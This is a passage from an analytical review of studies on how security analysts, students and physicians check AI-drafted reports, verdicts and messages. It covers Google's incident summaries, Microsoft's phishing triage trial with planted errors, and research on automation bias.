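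Layout seems to have mattered as well. Median reuse was 69.8% in the 38 tickets that used the original instructions and 94.2% in the 15 that used the revised version, which changed only how the report was arranged. It was 98.2% in the 55 tickets where analysts used instructions they had written themselves. These groups are not strictly comparable, because analysts who wrote their own instructions may already have liked the tool more. But a high reuse score probably reflects in part how closely a draft matches the analyst's preferred format, and a flawed draft can match it as easily as a sound one.

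The Companion also appears to have saved time. Of its three main users, one estimated that it saved half their usual time, another about 40%, and the third 10 minutes per ticket. Nobody had timed them working without it, so the researchers' overall estimate of 30–50% depends on the analysts' recollections.

### When the analyst writes first

With the Companion, the model writes and the analyst corrects, but analysts also write text themselves and have a model correct it. In *LLMs in the SOC*, Singh, Tariq and colleagues (2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security company eSentire sent to GPT-4 between May 2023 and March 2024. The model was not connected to the internet or to eSentire's systems, so analysts had to paste in whatever they wanted help with.

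In 31% of the queries, analysts wanted help with computer commands, usually to find out what a command did. Another 22% were about writing, such as "make this better" or a request to correct the grammar of an incident description, and 11% were about code. In 75% of the multi-step conversations, the analyst sent only two or three queries, sometimes asking for one improvement after another to the same text.

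Someone who asks a model to polish a paragraph already knows what it should mean, so they are more likely to notice a changed fact than someone reading a model's account of an unfamiliar incident. The model could still make a subtler change, such as turning "may have" into "has", and a tired analyst might prefer the smoother sentence.

Singh and colleagues conclude that analysts used the model to understand evidence and kept the decisions for themselves. The queries fit that interpretation, but understanding evidence and making decisions are harder to separate in practice. If an analyst asks what a command does and the model wrongly describes it as routine maintenance, the analyst may close the ticket on that basis without ever asking for a verdict. In 3% of the multi-step conversations, the analyst had the model explain a command and then summarise it, apparently to prepare a report. Any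 mistake in the explanation could then appear in the report under the analyst's name.

The logs can't show how often that happened. Singh and colleagues categorised the queries but not the model's answers, partly because they often had no objective way to judge how useful an answer was, and they did not compare the answers with the filed reports. In *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026), Ndichu, Ban and colleagues caution that these adoption figures come from a single organisation and don't measure the quality or accuracy of investigations. Only a small share of the 87 core studies they reviewed on AI for handling security alerts came from working SOCs.

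The 45 analysts were volunteers, and most used the model only occasionally. One sent about 600 queries, and 34 others were in a low-use group. The order of the most common tasks stayed the same when the researchers left out the heaviest users, so the general picture is probably reliable, at least for people who chose to try the tool. Over the ten months, the number of active analysts rose from 4 to a peak of 25 a month. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, plans a follow-up covering two years that will compare the logs with analysts' accounts of their experience.

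### Sceptics who became regular users

Over time, analysts may check a tool less, as one SOC manager predicted in an interview, or they may learn where it fails and check it more efficiently. Hahn, Mamoon and colleagues (2026) followed part of this process in the SOC of a multinational company in *A Sociotechnical, Practitioner-Centered Approach to Technology Adoption in Cybersecurity Operations*. Two PhD researchers worked alongside the security staff for six months and built tools with them, and 18 people took part. Two senior members of the team also worked on the university study, so the two studies' findings are not entirely independent.

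One tool drafts search queries for the SOC's logs. Early versions filled in generic or invented values, and analysts responded badly. Use of the tool increased after the researchers let analysts paste in the relevant logs and collected examples from the analysts' real work. Another tool turns the records of an incident into a report on its causes. Its instructions tell the model to reuse the details in those records and to write "Not available in provided data" instead of guessing.

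According to Hahn and colleagues, analysts treated the output as provisional and considered whether they could quickly compare a result with what they already knew, whether similar inputs gave similar results, and whether checking took more effort than the tool saved. These are sensible criteria for deciding whether to use a tool every day, but they are less useful for judging an individual draft, because a consistent tool that is easy to use can still be wrong about the incident at hand.

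Some of the interviews fit this account less well. One analyst, a new recruit, used the report tool regularly and started investigations with it to find an approach and understand the root cause of the alert. This analyst therefore saw the model's explanation before forming their own, and had little experience to test it against. Another said of a tool, "It helps with things I don't know", but those are the cases in which a reviewer is least able to recognise a mistake.

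Hahn and colleagues show that sceptical staff can become regular users once a tool fits their work. They did not measure how accurate the drafts were or how much of them analysts kept, and their data do not show whether checking got better or worse as staff used the tool more.

### How threat researchers judged drafted reports

Evidence from CTI itself is more limited. In *Can AI Do Intelligence Analysis?* (2026), Dimyanoglu, who writes the Predictive Defense blog, described an attempt to automate analysis using structured analytic techniques. Intelligence analysts use these methods to counter their own biases, for instance by listing rival explanations and trying to refute each one. Trained groups normally do this together, and private companies seldom have the time.

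The system gave each stage to a separate AI agent, a model that acts on its own within a set role. One agent interviewed the client, and another chose sources from a list with reliability scores. A collector agent copied passages word for word without being told the question, so that it could not select evidence to suit an answer. Other agents then proposed scenarios, tried to refute them and checked assumptions, and the last agent wrote the report.

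Dimyanoglu concluded that the system did not work. This was one person's weekend project, so it is weak evidence of what a well-funded team could build with current models. Reviewers could check each claim against the system's word-for-word extracts, which had reliability scores. The finished report, however, put its key assessment before any caveats or methodology so that a client could read it in under 30 seconds. The report also explained its position and included alternative scenarios, but a reviewer without the extracts could not tell whether the sources supported that explanation. A team that adopts such a system because it has no time for structured analysis may not have time to check the system's analysis either.

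Chen and colleagues provide the best record of how professional threat researchers judge drafted reports. They first compared drafts by GPT-4o and other models with what experts wanted. A typical complaint was "This is generally accurate but sparse". One draft described the hacking group WIRTE in a single line about its affiliations. The experts' version added its history, its usual victims and how it breaks into networks.

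Other mistakes were technical. One model mistook the identifier of a software change for the digital fingerprint of a malicious file. A defender who searched for that fingerprint would find nothing and might wrongly conclude that the network was clean. Another draft gave the correct code for an attack technique but the wrong name. Experts can catch such errors by looking up each code, but the drafts look exact, so a hurried reader has little reason to check.

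Chen and colleagues built the Threat Research Agent, which analysts at their company now use in their daily work. It searches for related articles, drafts a report with citations and checks technical details against outside sources such as VirusTotal. Experts then review the draft, and the system uses their corrections to improve later drafts.

The published feedback is mostly favourable. One expert praised a draft for including the fact that many MikroTik routers had an administrator account with a blank password, saying, "I actually read several articles myself but did not surface this detail." Another approved of how a draft handled an attribution that deserved only medium confidence, but was surprised that some facts about the vulnerability came from a third party instead of the US government's cybersecurity agency. A third draft dealt with a suspected but unconfirmed link between groups,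 and its reviewer thought it pulled in "too much". So these reviewers considered sources and the limits of claims, at least in the cases Chen and colleagues chose to publish. There are no figures for how many drafts the experts accepted, edited or rejected.

Chen and colleagues report that experts regard the improved drafts as ready to publish, but the drafts' scores were more mixed. GPT-4o assigned the scores, after the researchers had adjusted its judgments until they agreed with experts' more than 95% of the time. With o3-mini as the underlying model, the system's descriptions of attackers averaged 4.8 out of 5 for clarity but only 3.4 for attribution, which here means how well the text links its claims to the source. Attribution is what a reviewer most needs to check. Newer models would probably score higher on both clarity and attribution.

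The experts want more context, but reviewers who reward added detail without checking its source will encourage more unsupported detail. In one comparison, analysts preferred a long summary about a group called Water Gamayun to a short one. The long summary describes the group as known for espionage and active since at least April 2024, but neither claim appears in the article being summarised. Both claims may well be true, but a reviewer would need to find another source before approving them.

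The praised MikroTik draft also wrongly claims, with high confidence, that the attackers used stolen credentials. Nothing else in the draft supports this, and the password was blank, so the attackers didn't need to steal it. The expert's published comment doesn't mention the claim, though Chen and colleagues may have printed only part of the feedback.

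## Controlled experiments with security analysts and students

Experiments can test whether analysts notice when a reassuring draft is wrong, which workplace records don't show. Researchers can plant an error and compare people who see the AI's output with people who work without it. Google and Microsoft have both run experiments with professional analysts, but only Microsoft planted errors, and neither company tested threat briefings. The only experiment that used real threat intelligence reports tested students.

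### Google's drafted incident summaries

When Google's security analysts finish an investigation, they write a short summary for colleagues, auditors and lawyers. In *Integrating Large Language Models into Security Incident Response*, Kramer, Rosique and colleagues (2025) tested whether a language model could write these summaries, or at least help. They recruited 18 Google analysts, 12 of whom had more than ten years' experience with security incidents, and picked 50 real incidents from 2022 and 2023, ten for each of five common types such as phishing and malware. They chose older incidents because language models were unlikely to have influenced the original summaries. The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, received the case notes without the final summary.

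In the first part of the study, 15 analysts read the notes for an incident and chose between the original human summary and the model's. The summaries were labeled A and B in random order. One analyst apparently took a colleague's summary for the model's and complained that it contained "hallucinations". The analysts preferred the human summary in 128 of 211 comparisons (61%) and the model's in the rest. They preferred the human summary in 33 of the 42 malware comparisons but were about evenly split on phishing and on coin mining, in which attackers use a victim's computers to generate cryptocurrency.

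The analysts explained each choice. In 73 comparisons (35%) they said the model's summary left something out, and in 89 (42%) they said it contained an inaccuracy. Some of the inaccuracies were serious. One summary implied that Google's defences had stopped malware before it ran, when its first stage had already run. Another said a project's owner was improving security, which the notes did not mention. The analysts found factual errors in the human summaries in only 9 comparisons. But they also praised the model in 87 comparisons (41%) for including relevant details, many of which were missing from the human version.

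These percentages are shares of comparisons, not of summaries. About four analysts saw each incident, so one mistake could count several times, and a mistake that nobody mentioned wasn't counted. Some of the omissions probably also resulted from the model's instructions, which were to write two or three sentences that a junior colleague could follow, without technical words, code or dates. The judges were mostly veterans, and several wanted the technical details.

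The model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, is also old. *Gemini breaks new ground with a faster model, longer context, AI agents* (Hassabis, 2024) announced it in May 2024 as a lightweight model designed for speed and efficiency. The research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into one score, ranks it 183rd of 242 models, down from 7th of 58 at its release (*Gemini 1.5 Flash (May 2024)*). The experiments ran from July to December 2024. A current model would very likely leave out and invent much less, so the 35% and 42% are poor estimates for drafts that analysts receive today.

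### How much the analysts edited

In the second part, 15 analysts wrote 142 summaries of incidents they had not seen in the first part. They started 75 from a draft by the model and 67 from scratch.

The median edit changed 85 characters, or 27% of the draft. Kramer and colleagues counted the characters that differed (the Levenshtein distance) and divided the total by the length of the draft. In a quarter of the drafts, analysts changed less than 1%.

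Analysts changed those drafts by less than 1%. The paper describes this as the change the drafts "required", but the data don't show whether they needed more. A crucial correction can take a single word, so this group could include sound drafts, drafts with one important fix and drafts whose errors nobody noticed.

Analysts also rated their own edits, and reported correcting factual errors at least "a little" in 44 of the 75 drafts (59%). That is more than the 42% from the first part, although the drafts came from the same set of 50. People may notice more errors when they have to produce the final text themselves and are asked directly about its facts. Some may also have counted small wording changes as corrections.

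Analysts took an average of 250 seconds to edit a draft and 310 seconds to write a summary from scratch, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.208). Both figures include the time analysts spent reading about an unfamiliar incident, which may have hidden a saving in writing time. At Google, the person who writes a summary normally knows the case already, but CTI analysts often review accounts of intrusions they did not investigate, so reading is part of their job.

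Analysts rated editing as easier than starting from scratch for 36 drafts (48%) and harder for 13 (17%). Of the 13 analysts who completed a survey afterwards, 7 preferred to work from drafts and 5 preferred to write alone. Five thought working from drafts gave better summaries, five thought writing alone did, and three saw no difference.

Most of the sceptics disliked having to check facts, but one objected for a different reason. This analyst said that writing a summary "forces me to zoom out of the details" and confirm that the investigation answered its original questions. An analyst who starts from a finished draft may skip that step, and measuring how much the text changed wouldn't show this.

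### Whether errors survived the editing

For the last part, two analysts who had not taken part in the earlier parts compared the 75 edited summaries with the original human ones. In 150 comparisons, they preferred the edited version 116 times (77%) and the original 17 times (11%), and judged the two about equal in the remaining 17.

Nobody counted the errors that remained in the edited summaries. The researchers who analysed the comments could not, because they would have had to compare every edited summary with its case notes, which Google considered too sensitive for them to see. Kramer and colleagues warn that tired analysts may let some errors through, and suggest that organisations regularly check a sample.

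The 77% can't replace that count, because a vote records which of two texts a reader likes better overall. A summary with one false sentence can beat an accurate one that omits how the attackers got in. The edited summaries were also longer, with a median of 345 characters against 264 for the originals, which left more room for detail. In the first part, relevant detail was the most common reason for favouring the model's version. The two judges may also have overlooked the same plausible mistakes as the editors. The vote could therefore have come out the same even if 15 of the 75 edited summaries still contained a false statement.

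The comparison also gave the edited summaries an advantage. Analysts had written the originals during ordinary work, perhaps in a hurry, while the editors knew they were in a study and had a list of what makes a good summary. A fairer comparison would have used the 67 summaries that participants wrote from scratch under the same conditions, but the judges didn't compare those.

It is still encouraging that experienced analysts repaired many poor drafts, though drafts that so often need repair also keep reviewers alert.

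### Microsoft's planted errors

In *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent*, Bono (2025) directly measured how often analysts accept a wrong verdict from a tool that reads emails employees have reported as suspicious, judges whether each is malicious and gives a short explanation. Bono works at Microsoft, which sells the tool.

Bono recruited 167 professional security analysts from outside the company and had each sort 25 emails. One group of 52 worked without AI, and another 56 saw the AI tool's verdicts and explanations. A third group received the emails in the tool's order but didn't know about the tool, which let Bono separate the benefit of the ordering from the effect of the verdicts.

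The tool had made no mistakes on the emails in the study, so Bono created some. Each analyst's queue contained one real attack that the tool appeared to call harmless and one harmless email that it appeared to call malicious. For the false "harmless" verdicts, he used a generic explanation from a similar email, and he made sure that no false explanation obviously contradicted the message. Analysts who saw the verdicts also learned that roughly 80% of "malicious" verdicts and 95% of "not malicious" verdicts were correct. Their pay depended partly on speed and accuracy, and correctly identifying an attack earned four times as many points as correctly identifying a harmless email.

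| Tool's verdict | Emails per queue | Analysts who saw the verdict and agreed | Analysts without AI who reached the same verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Malicious, correct | 4 | 88% | 82% |
| Malicious, wrong | 1 | 54% | 48% |
| Harmless, correct | 19 | 86% | 65% |
| Harmless, wrong | 1 | 46% | 17% |

Professional analysts with a financial incentive to catch attacks missed 46% of them when the tool wrongly indicated that there were none, compared with 17% for analysts without AI (p = 0.001).

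Analysts with AI accepted 54% of the wrong "malicious" verdicts, but this isn't evidence of heavy over-reliance, because 48% of the analysts without AI made the same mistake. Those emails looked suspicious even without an AI verdict. Analysts with AI also spent 53% more time on malicious emails than the group without it. These results support Bono's conclusion that analysts did not rubber-stamp "malicious" verdicts, but his data also show clear over-reliance on "harmless" verdicts.

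The tool still helped overall. By the table's percentages, both groups caught about four of the five real attacks in each queue. Analysts without AI wrongly flagged about seven of the 20 harmless emails, while analysts who saw the AI's verdicts wrongly flagged about three. This result applies to a tool that misses one attack in five. If it missed more, analysts who trusted it would soon catch fewer attacks than analysts working alone.

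Bono argues that Microsoft's product is right to close the emails it considers harmless without showing them to anyone, because analysts mostly agree with those verdicts anyway. This is disputable, since analysts who looked at the emails still caught 54% of the planted attacks, and automatic closing would have caught none. A SOC might reasonably accept those misses to avoid reading 20 of every 25 emails. A threat intelligence team that stopped reading the drafts in which a model reports no relevant threat would be taking the same risk, usually without knowing how often the model is wrong.

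The analysts had a screenshot, the message text, its links and its attachments in one folder, so they could check a verdict in a minute or two. Threat briefings take longer to verify, so analysts could well be more likely to accept a reassuring sentence in one too easily.

### Students with a chatbot

Help Net Security's *LLMs can boost cybersecurity decisions, but not for everyone* (2025) covered another experiment. It reported that people with a language model did better on routine tasks but sometimes followed its wrong suggestions on harder ones. The first claim is fair, but the second goes further than the evidence in the experiment's paper.

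In *LLMs in Cybersecurity*, Pekaric, Zech and Mattson (2025) gave six security tasks to two groups of master's students with a background in the field. Eleven students worked unaided, and ten could use any language model they liked. The tasks followed the syllabus of CompTIA Security+, a common entry-level certificate.

Students with a model did better on the easy tasks. 88% of them correctly identified one legitimate email, compared with 18% of the unaided students. The students with a model also ranked passwords by strength more accurately and rated possible responses to an incident more consistently.

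Students who used a model gave worse answers to some of the hard questions. When matching defensive measures to types of attack, they often chose redundancy, which means keeping spare systems and copies, against attacks that exploit unknown flaws, where it gives little protection. On another hard question, several missed that the right answer was sharing threat intelligence.

Pekaric and colleagues didn't plant any wrong suggestions, and they don't report the models' answers. A student who answered wrongly may have followed bad advice, ignored good advice or not used a model at all, since some students chose to answer harder questions without one. The researchers suspect that fluent answers made mistakes hard to notice, which is reasonable, but their experiment couldn't confirm it.

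The "not for everyone" in the headline refers to resilience, which the researchers measured with six questions about how well a person recovers from stress. Among the ten students who used a model, those with higher resilience scores did much better on the tasks (a correlation of 0.86). But the ten students' resilience scores were nearly identical, with a standard deviation of 0.88 on a scale from 6 to 30, so the correlation is a weak basis for deciding who should work with AI. No student did the tasks both with and without a model, so the data can't show who benefited from one. Pekaric and colleagues call the study exploratory and warn against generalising from it.

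*Bridging Expertise Gaps* (Tariq, Singh and colleagues, 2025) provides somewhat better evidence on why people accept wrong advice. In the experiment, 34 people judged whether emails were phishing and 24 judged whether network traffic records showed an intrusion. None were professional security analysts. Each person judged some cases alone and others while chatting with an assistant, which used Llama 2 for the emails and the more capable GPT-4 for the traffic.

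With the assistant, people raised fewer false alarms about emails and missed fewer intrusions. They also accepted its suggestions more readily when the wording was definite, whether or not the suggestions were right. In the Slate Heron draft, "We assess with high confidence" might make a reviewer more likely to accept the claim, even though the confidence was unfounded.

Each participant judged only three emails or two traffic records with the assistant, so the gains in accuracy are rough estimates. In the traffic task, everyone worked alone first, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. Both models are also much weaker than current ones. The finding about definite answers probably depends less on the model's age, since a newer model can sound just as sure when it is wrong.

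### When the advice comes with an AI label

The experiment with material closest to CTI is *Algorithm Perception When Using Threat Intelligence in Vulnerability Risk Assessment* (van Gerwen, Papotti and colleagues, 2026), which tested how people react to the source of a recommendation. It used eight reports from the Dutch National Cyber Security Center, the government body that warns Dutch organisations about software flaws. Each report described a flaw and what was known about attacks on it. The researchers shortened the reports and added a recommendation to rate the likelihood of attack as medium or high.

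The participants were 57 master's students in computer science at two universities. They had three hours of teaching on threat intelligence and risk assessment, and did the experiment the next day. The researchers attributed the recommendations to two invented sources. For half of the reports, the source was "A. Milliband", described as a senior human analyst with over 15 years' experience. For the other half, it was "HackHunter", described as an established machine-learning algorithm with high accuracy scores. The researchers also reversed half of the recommendations so that they contradicted the center's real rating, and students saw right and wrong advice under both names.

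Students were more likely to disagree with recommendations labeled as coming from HackHunter, the algorithm, than with those labeled as a human expert's. The AI label multiplied the odds of disagreement by about 1.9 (95% confidence interval 1.3 to 2.8; regression coefficient 0.65, p = 0.001). The paper doesn't give the raw percentages, but if students disagreed with 35% of the human expert's recommendations, for example, odds 1.9 times as high would mean that they disagreed with about 51% of HackHunter's.

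Security experience had the opposite effect (coefficient −0.71, p = 0.003). Students with some experience had about half the odds of disagreeing. The analysis estimated one effect for both labels, so it shows that these students agreed more in general, but not that they trusted AI more than other students did. Experience with machine learning made no detectable difference.

Experienced students agreed more, but the data don't support the idea that this was because they could recognise good advice. Students as a whole had 1.4 times the odds of disagreeing with a wrong recommendation as with a right one, but this was not statistically significant (p = 0.071). Van Gerwen and colleagues also looked for signs that experienced students reacted differently to wrong advice, and found none. Their extra agreement may have been over-reliance as much as expertise. However, the choice was only between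 medium and high, and a careful reader could sometimes have had good reasons to disagree with the center.

The size of these effects is uncertain. Each student judged eight reports, but the published regression has no term for the individual student, so the p-value for experience is probably too low. The paper also reports in one place that 51% of students had security experience and in another that 60% had none. The two sources differed in more than whether they were human or AI. Students might have deferred to anyone with 15 years in the field, and a label such as "junior analyst" might have removed the gap.

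The students rated how biased each report and its recommendation seemed, and their ratings for the algorithm and the other source were statistically equivalent. They considered advice biased mainly when they disagreed with it, whichever source had given it. So the label made students more likely to overrule the advice, even though it did not make the advice seem more biased to them.

Van Gerwen and colleagues present the study as a preliminary test and call for experiments with professionals. Students have nothing at stake if a hospital goes offline, so they may treat a recommendation differently from analysts who have to answer for their ratings.

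### How people can distrust AI and keep its text

These students were warier of advice when they thought a machine had given it, but professionals often keep most of what a model writes. The typical edit at Google changed about a quarter of the draft, and median draft reuse in the university SOC was 96.7%. Both findings can hold because agreeing with a recommendation and using a draft are different decisions.

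A student who reads that HackHunter rates a flaw as high risk has a source and a rating to judge, and can disagree by picking the other rating. An analyst who rejects a finished summary has to write another, so editing the draft is easier, even if drafts save only a minute, as the averages at Google suggest.

Analysts who start with a draft also mostly look for mistakes in its sentences, so they may never ask what is missing. Starting with a blank page would make them decide what the reader needs to know. At Google, analysts corrected facts and swapped details, but the median length barely changed, from 349 characters to 345.

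Being able to edit probably also reduces aversion to AI advice. *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) summarises earlier research in which people lost confidence in an AI system faster than in a human forecaster after both made the same mistakes, but were less averse to the AI when they could modify its advice. Van Gerwen's students could only agree or disagree, whereas an analyst with a draft can delete the sentence that bothers them and feel in control of the rest.

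Analysts may also override AI drafts to protect their reputation. *Reputational Algorithm Aversion* (2024) presents an economic model in which relying on an algorithm signals low ability, so workers override it even when it is more accurate than they are. Applied to briefings, the model would predict that analysts change the parts colleagues associate with expertise, such as the attribution or the forecast. They could reuse routine sentences without losing prestige, because readers can't see who wrote them. Banstola and colleagues found that analysts kept a draft's text far more often than its verdict, but the analysts' knowledge of their own campus is enough to explain many of the changed verdicts.

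Distrust of the model's judgment therefore offers only partial protection. Suppose an analyst believes that language models are bad at attribution. She rightly deletes the group's name and the forecast from the Slate Heron draft, but keeps the last sentence because advice to install an update seems harmless. She has shown both algorithm aversion and over-reliance in reviewing one paragraph, and the hospital director still installs the wrong update.

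A simpler explanation for at least part of the contrast is that the experiments involved different people. Van Gerwen's participants were students, while most of Google's had over ten years' experience. If experience makes people more agreeable, as it seemed to among the students, professionals might react little to an AI label. Nobody has yet tested both decisions on the same analysts. Researchers could do so by giving them identical briefings and telling half that a model wrote the text and the other half that a colleague did. If analysts reuse text because it saves effort, the label should affect their verdicts much more than the amount of text they keep.

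## Time pressure and missed errors in experiments outside cybersecurity

Verifying a briefing with 25 checkable claims takes 75 minutes if each claim needs three minutes. An analyst with 20 minutes can check six of them. If one claim is false and the analyst picks the six at random, the chance of catching it is 24%. Real analysts don't choose at random, and experiments in medicine, education and national security give some idea of what helps reviewers and what misleads them.

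### What fits into 20 minutes

A reviewer who checks *k* of *n* claims at random has a *k*/*n* chance of catching a single false one. If two claims are false, the chance of catching both is *k*(*k* − 1) / [*n*(*n* − 1)], which is much lower than *k*/*n* when the reviewer only has time to check a small share of the claims.

| Time available | Claims checked (of 25) | Chance of catching one false claim | Chance of catching both of two false claims |
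| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 20 minutes | 6 | 24% | 5% |
| 40 minutes | 13 | 52% | 26% |
| 60 minutes | 20 | 80% | 63% |
| 75 minutes | 25 | 100% | 100% |

The three minutes per check is an assumption. Once an analyst has a source open, checking a second claim against it may take seconds, while checking an attribution can take an hour and leave the answer uncertain. The calculation also ignores anything the draft leaves out, such as Norvane's November notice in the Slate Heron example. An analyst who spends six of the 20 minutes searching for newer information has time for only four checks, so the chance of catching the false claim falls to 16%.

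Experience improves these odds mainly by helping the analyst choose which claims to check. Suppose that ten of the 25 claims are attributions, forecasts or advice, and that four out of five false claims are of these kinds. A veteran who knows this and spends all six checks on those ten claims has a 48% chance of catching the false one (0.8 × 6/10), twice the random rate. Veterans may also work faster. At two minutes per claim, they could make ten checks in the slot.

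Fluent prose makes it harder to see which claims need checking. In a colleague's hurried draft, a vague date, a missing source or an awkward sentence often reveals a weak passage, but a language model writes invented passages as smoothly as the rest. Ibrahim and colleagues warn that people may mistake polish for reliability, and that they may accept a model's output without checking it when a task demands more time or attention than they have. An analyst who checks the claims that look most doubtful can do worse than one who picks claims at random. If the six checks go to the ten claims that look most doubtful, and the false claim is among those only one time in five, the chance of catching it is 12%.

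Experiments suggest that well-written explanations can mislead people in this way. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), participants relied more on an AI system's predictions when they came with a model-written explanation. Much of the increase came from cases where the prediction was wrong, so overall accuracy didn't improve. In *AI Knows Best?* (2025), a study of decisions about tutoring, written reasoning made people significantly more likely to follow wrong suggestions (p = 0.004), but highlighting within the text made no measurable difference. Among participants who saw written reasoning without highlighting, professional tutors were about as likely to follow wrong suggestions as people without that background.

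These findings plausibly apply to briefings, because a briefing is a written argument for its conclusions. The tasks were much smaller, though, and each had a known answer that participants could find without opening several sources.

### Planted errors in messages to patients

More than 100 US health systems use AI to help clinicians with their inboxes, for instance by drafting replies to patients. Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in such drafts and counted how many got through. According to Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages*, 20 practising primary care physicians reviewed 18 drafts, four of which contained a significant error:

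- a misspelled medicine name,
- outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination,
- a failure to recognise urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and
- a reply that treated a child's diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes, as a stomach bug.

At least 13 of the 20 physicians missed each of the four errors, and only one physician corrected them all. PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that physicians missed the errors in an average of 66.6% of the flawed drafts. This is slightly inconsistent with Medical Economics' report that only five physicians flagged the ketoacidosis, though the average is about two thirds either way. If 15 physicians missed that error and at least 13 missed each of the others, the average is at least 67.5%.

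Seven to nine of the 20 physicians sent each flawed draft without editing it. At least 13 missed each error, so at least four must have edited the draft but left the error in. Afterwards, 15 said the drafts were safe to use, and at least 14 of those 15 had just sent one or more of the errors.

Biro and colleagues suggest that the physicians became less vigilant because most drafts were sound. This is plausible, but every physician worked from drafts, so the experiment can't show how many would have made the same mistakes without them. A physician who overlooks ketoacidosis in a draft might also overlook it in the parent's message. Bono's phishing experiment included a group without AI, which makes it possible to attribute many of the missed attacks to the tool's verdicts.

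The physicians did about equally badly on omissions and factual errors, as Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. Language models that check other models' work are worse at catching omissions. Fox and colleagues gave such checkers pairs of clinical notes, one sound and one flawed, and measured how reliably they scored the flawed one lower. Across eight designs, the result was 0.79–0.94 when the flawed note contained added or altered content but only 0.50–0.63 when it lacked a fact, where 0.5 is chance.

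Fox and colleagues cite three audits of AI-drafted clinical notes in which omissions made up 54% to 86% of all errors. If threat briefings are similar, most errors in a draft are omissions, which an analyst would not find just by checking the 25 claims.

Physicians seem to behave differently when the drafts are part of their real work. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* covers 35 studies of AI-drafted replies published between 2023 and 2025. In live pilots, clinicians seldom used the drafts and nearly always had to edit them before sending. The drafts were usually longer than clinicians' own replies. Measured time savings were inconsistent, although many clinicians felt the drafts reduced their burden. Mistakes in the drafts are a likely reason for the disappointing savings, judging by the title of Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When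 Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes a study of 146,000 conversations between 10,105 patients and their doctors.

These pilots don't contradict Biro's result, because clinicians in a pilot can ignore a draft they dislike, whereas Biro's participants had to deal with all 18. Frequent editing doesn't show that clinicians caught the errors, since some of Biro's physicians edited drafts and still sent them with errors.

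CTI analysts could well miss more errors than Biro's physicians did. The physicians reviewed short messages, could compare them with the patient's question, and had enough training to recognise at least two of the errors. A briefing is longer, and its evidence is spread over several documents. But the physicians knew that no patient would be harmed, so they may have been less careful than usual.

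The consequences of a mistake also take longer to appear in CTI. A child with untreated ketoacidosis soon gets visibly worse, so the family will probably be back in touch. The hospital director who received the false attribution to Slate Heron may never find out it was wrong. Unlike most threat analysts, physicians are also personally liable for what they send.

Even strict accountability doesn't guarantee checking. Ibrahim and colleagues describe a court brief in which lawyers unknowingly cited six cases that a language model had invented, even though looking up a case takes minutes and the opposing side has good reason to do it.

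### Knowledge of AI and reliance on it

An analyst who knows where language models fail might use those six checks better. Horowitz and Kahn (2023) surveyed 9,000 adults in nine countries for *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, the largest test of whether knowledge of AI changes people's reliance on it.

Respondents saw a picture of an aircraft for a few seconds and judged whether it belonged to their own country or an adversary. In most rounds they then received advice from a source described as an AI algorithm or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The researchers randomly varied whether the advice was right and whether the source had been tested extensively or was still in training, and measured how often people switched.

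Horowitz and Kahn combined respondents' knowledge of AI, familiarity with it and experience using it into one index. Among people with the least AI background, the predicted chance of switching after AI advice was 20%. It rose to 25% for people with somewhat more, then fell to 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn compare this to the Dunning-Kruger effect, in which people who know a little about a subject overestimate how much they understand. On this view, novices are wary of AI, people with a little knowledge trust it too much, and those who know it well are more selective.

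The last part of that curve is the least certain. The average score on the index was 0.23 out of 1, and only 25 of about 9,000 respondents answered both knowledge questions correctly. The 16% is therefore a prediction from a fitted curve for people who were rare in the sample.

Switching also did not always mean over-reliance, because half of the advice was right. The better evidence that knowledge helps comes from respondents who did poorly in the practice rounds. When they switched, those with little AI background were right about 50% of the time, and those with the most were right nearly 70% of the time.

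Skill also mattered, as people who got every practice round right switched after AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. Unlike Van Gerwen's students, who were warier of advice labeled as coming from an algorithm, these respondents did not consistently prefer humans to AI. They followed a well-tested human most often, but when the source was still in training, they were more likely to follow an AI than a human.

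Using AI often may not be enough to keep CTI analysts from accepting its drafts too easily. Many analysts probably fall in the middle of the curve, since they use chatbots every day without having studied how the models fail. But Horowitz and Kahn ran the survey in 2022, when few people had experience with a chatbot, so the position of the peak may have changed. The task was also very different from reading a briefing. It involved no text, respondents could settle most of the easier cases by comparing the picture with a guide, and nobody was held accountable for mistakes.

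### West Point cadets and the general public

Results from members of the public may not apply to people who train for such decisions. Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university.

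In the easier rounds, the cadets followed wrong AI advice less than half as often as the public. They did so in 3.9% of all trials with AI advice, right or wrong, compared with 9.0% for the public. For rounds in which the advice was wrong, the researchers' statistical model gives 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for the public.

Kahn and colleagues also report that cadets and the public rejected correct AI advice about equally often, in 44.4% and 45.1% of trials respectively. They conclude that people reject good advice much more often than they accept bad advice.

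That conclusion is doubtful, because the figures appear to include people who already agreed with the advice. The public's 1,592 trials almost exactly match the number of easier rounds with AI advice (702 people × 5 rounds × 45%, or about 1,580). The advice was right in about half of those rounds, or roughly 800, and Kahn and colleagues count 718 of them as rejections. But people whose first answer was correct had no reason to change it, and there must have been many such cases, since the public got 52% of the practice rounds right and the cadets 77%. The true rate of under-reliance is therefore unknown and probably much lower than these numbers imply.

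Kahn and colleagues think military education and AI training may explain why the cadets followed bad advice less often, though they say they cannot prove it. Their own analysis gives little support to the AI part of this explanation. After they adjusted for AI background, trust in AI, practice scores, age and sex, the cadets' odds of following wrong advice were still about 0.4 times the public's, while AI background made no detectable difference. The groups also differed in other ways. The cadets took part three years after the public, and fewer than half of those invited did so, for a small amount of course credit.

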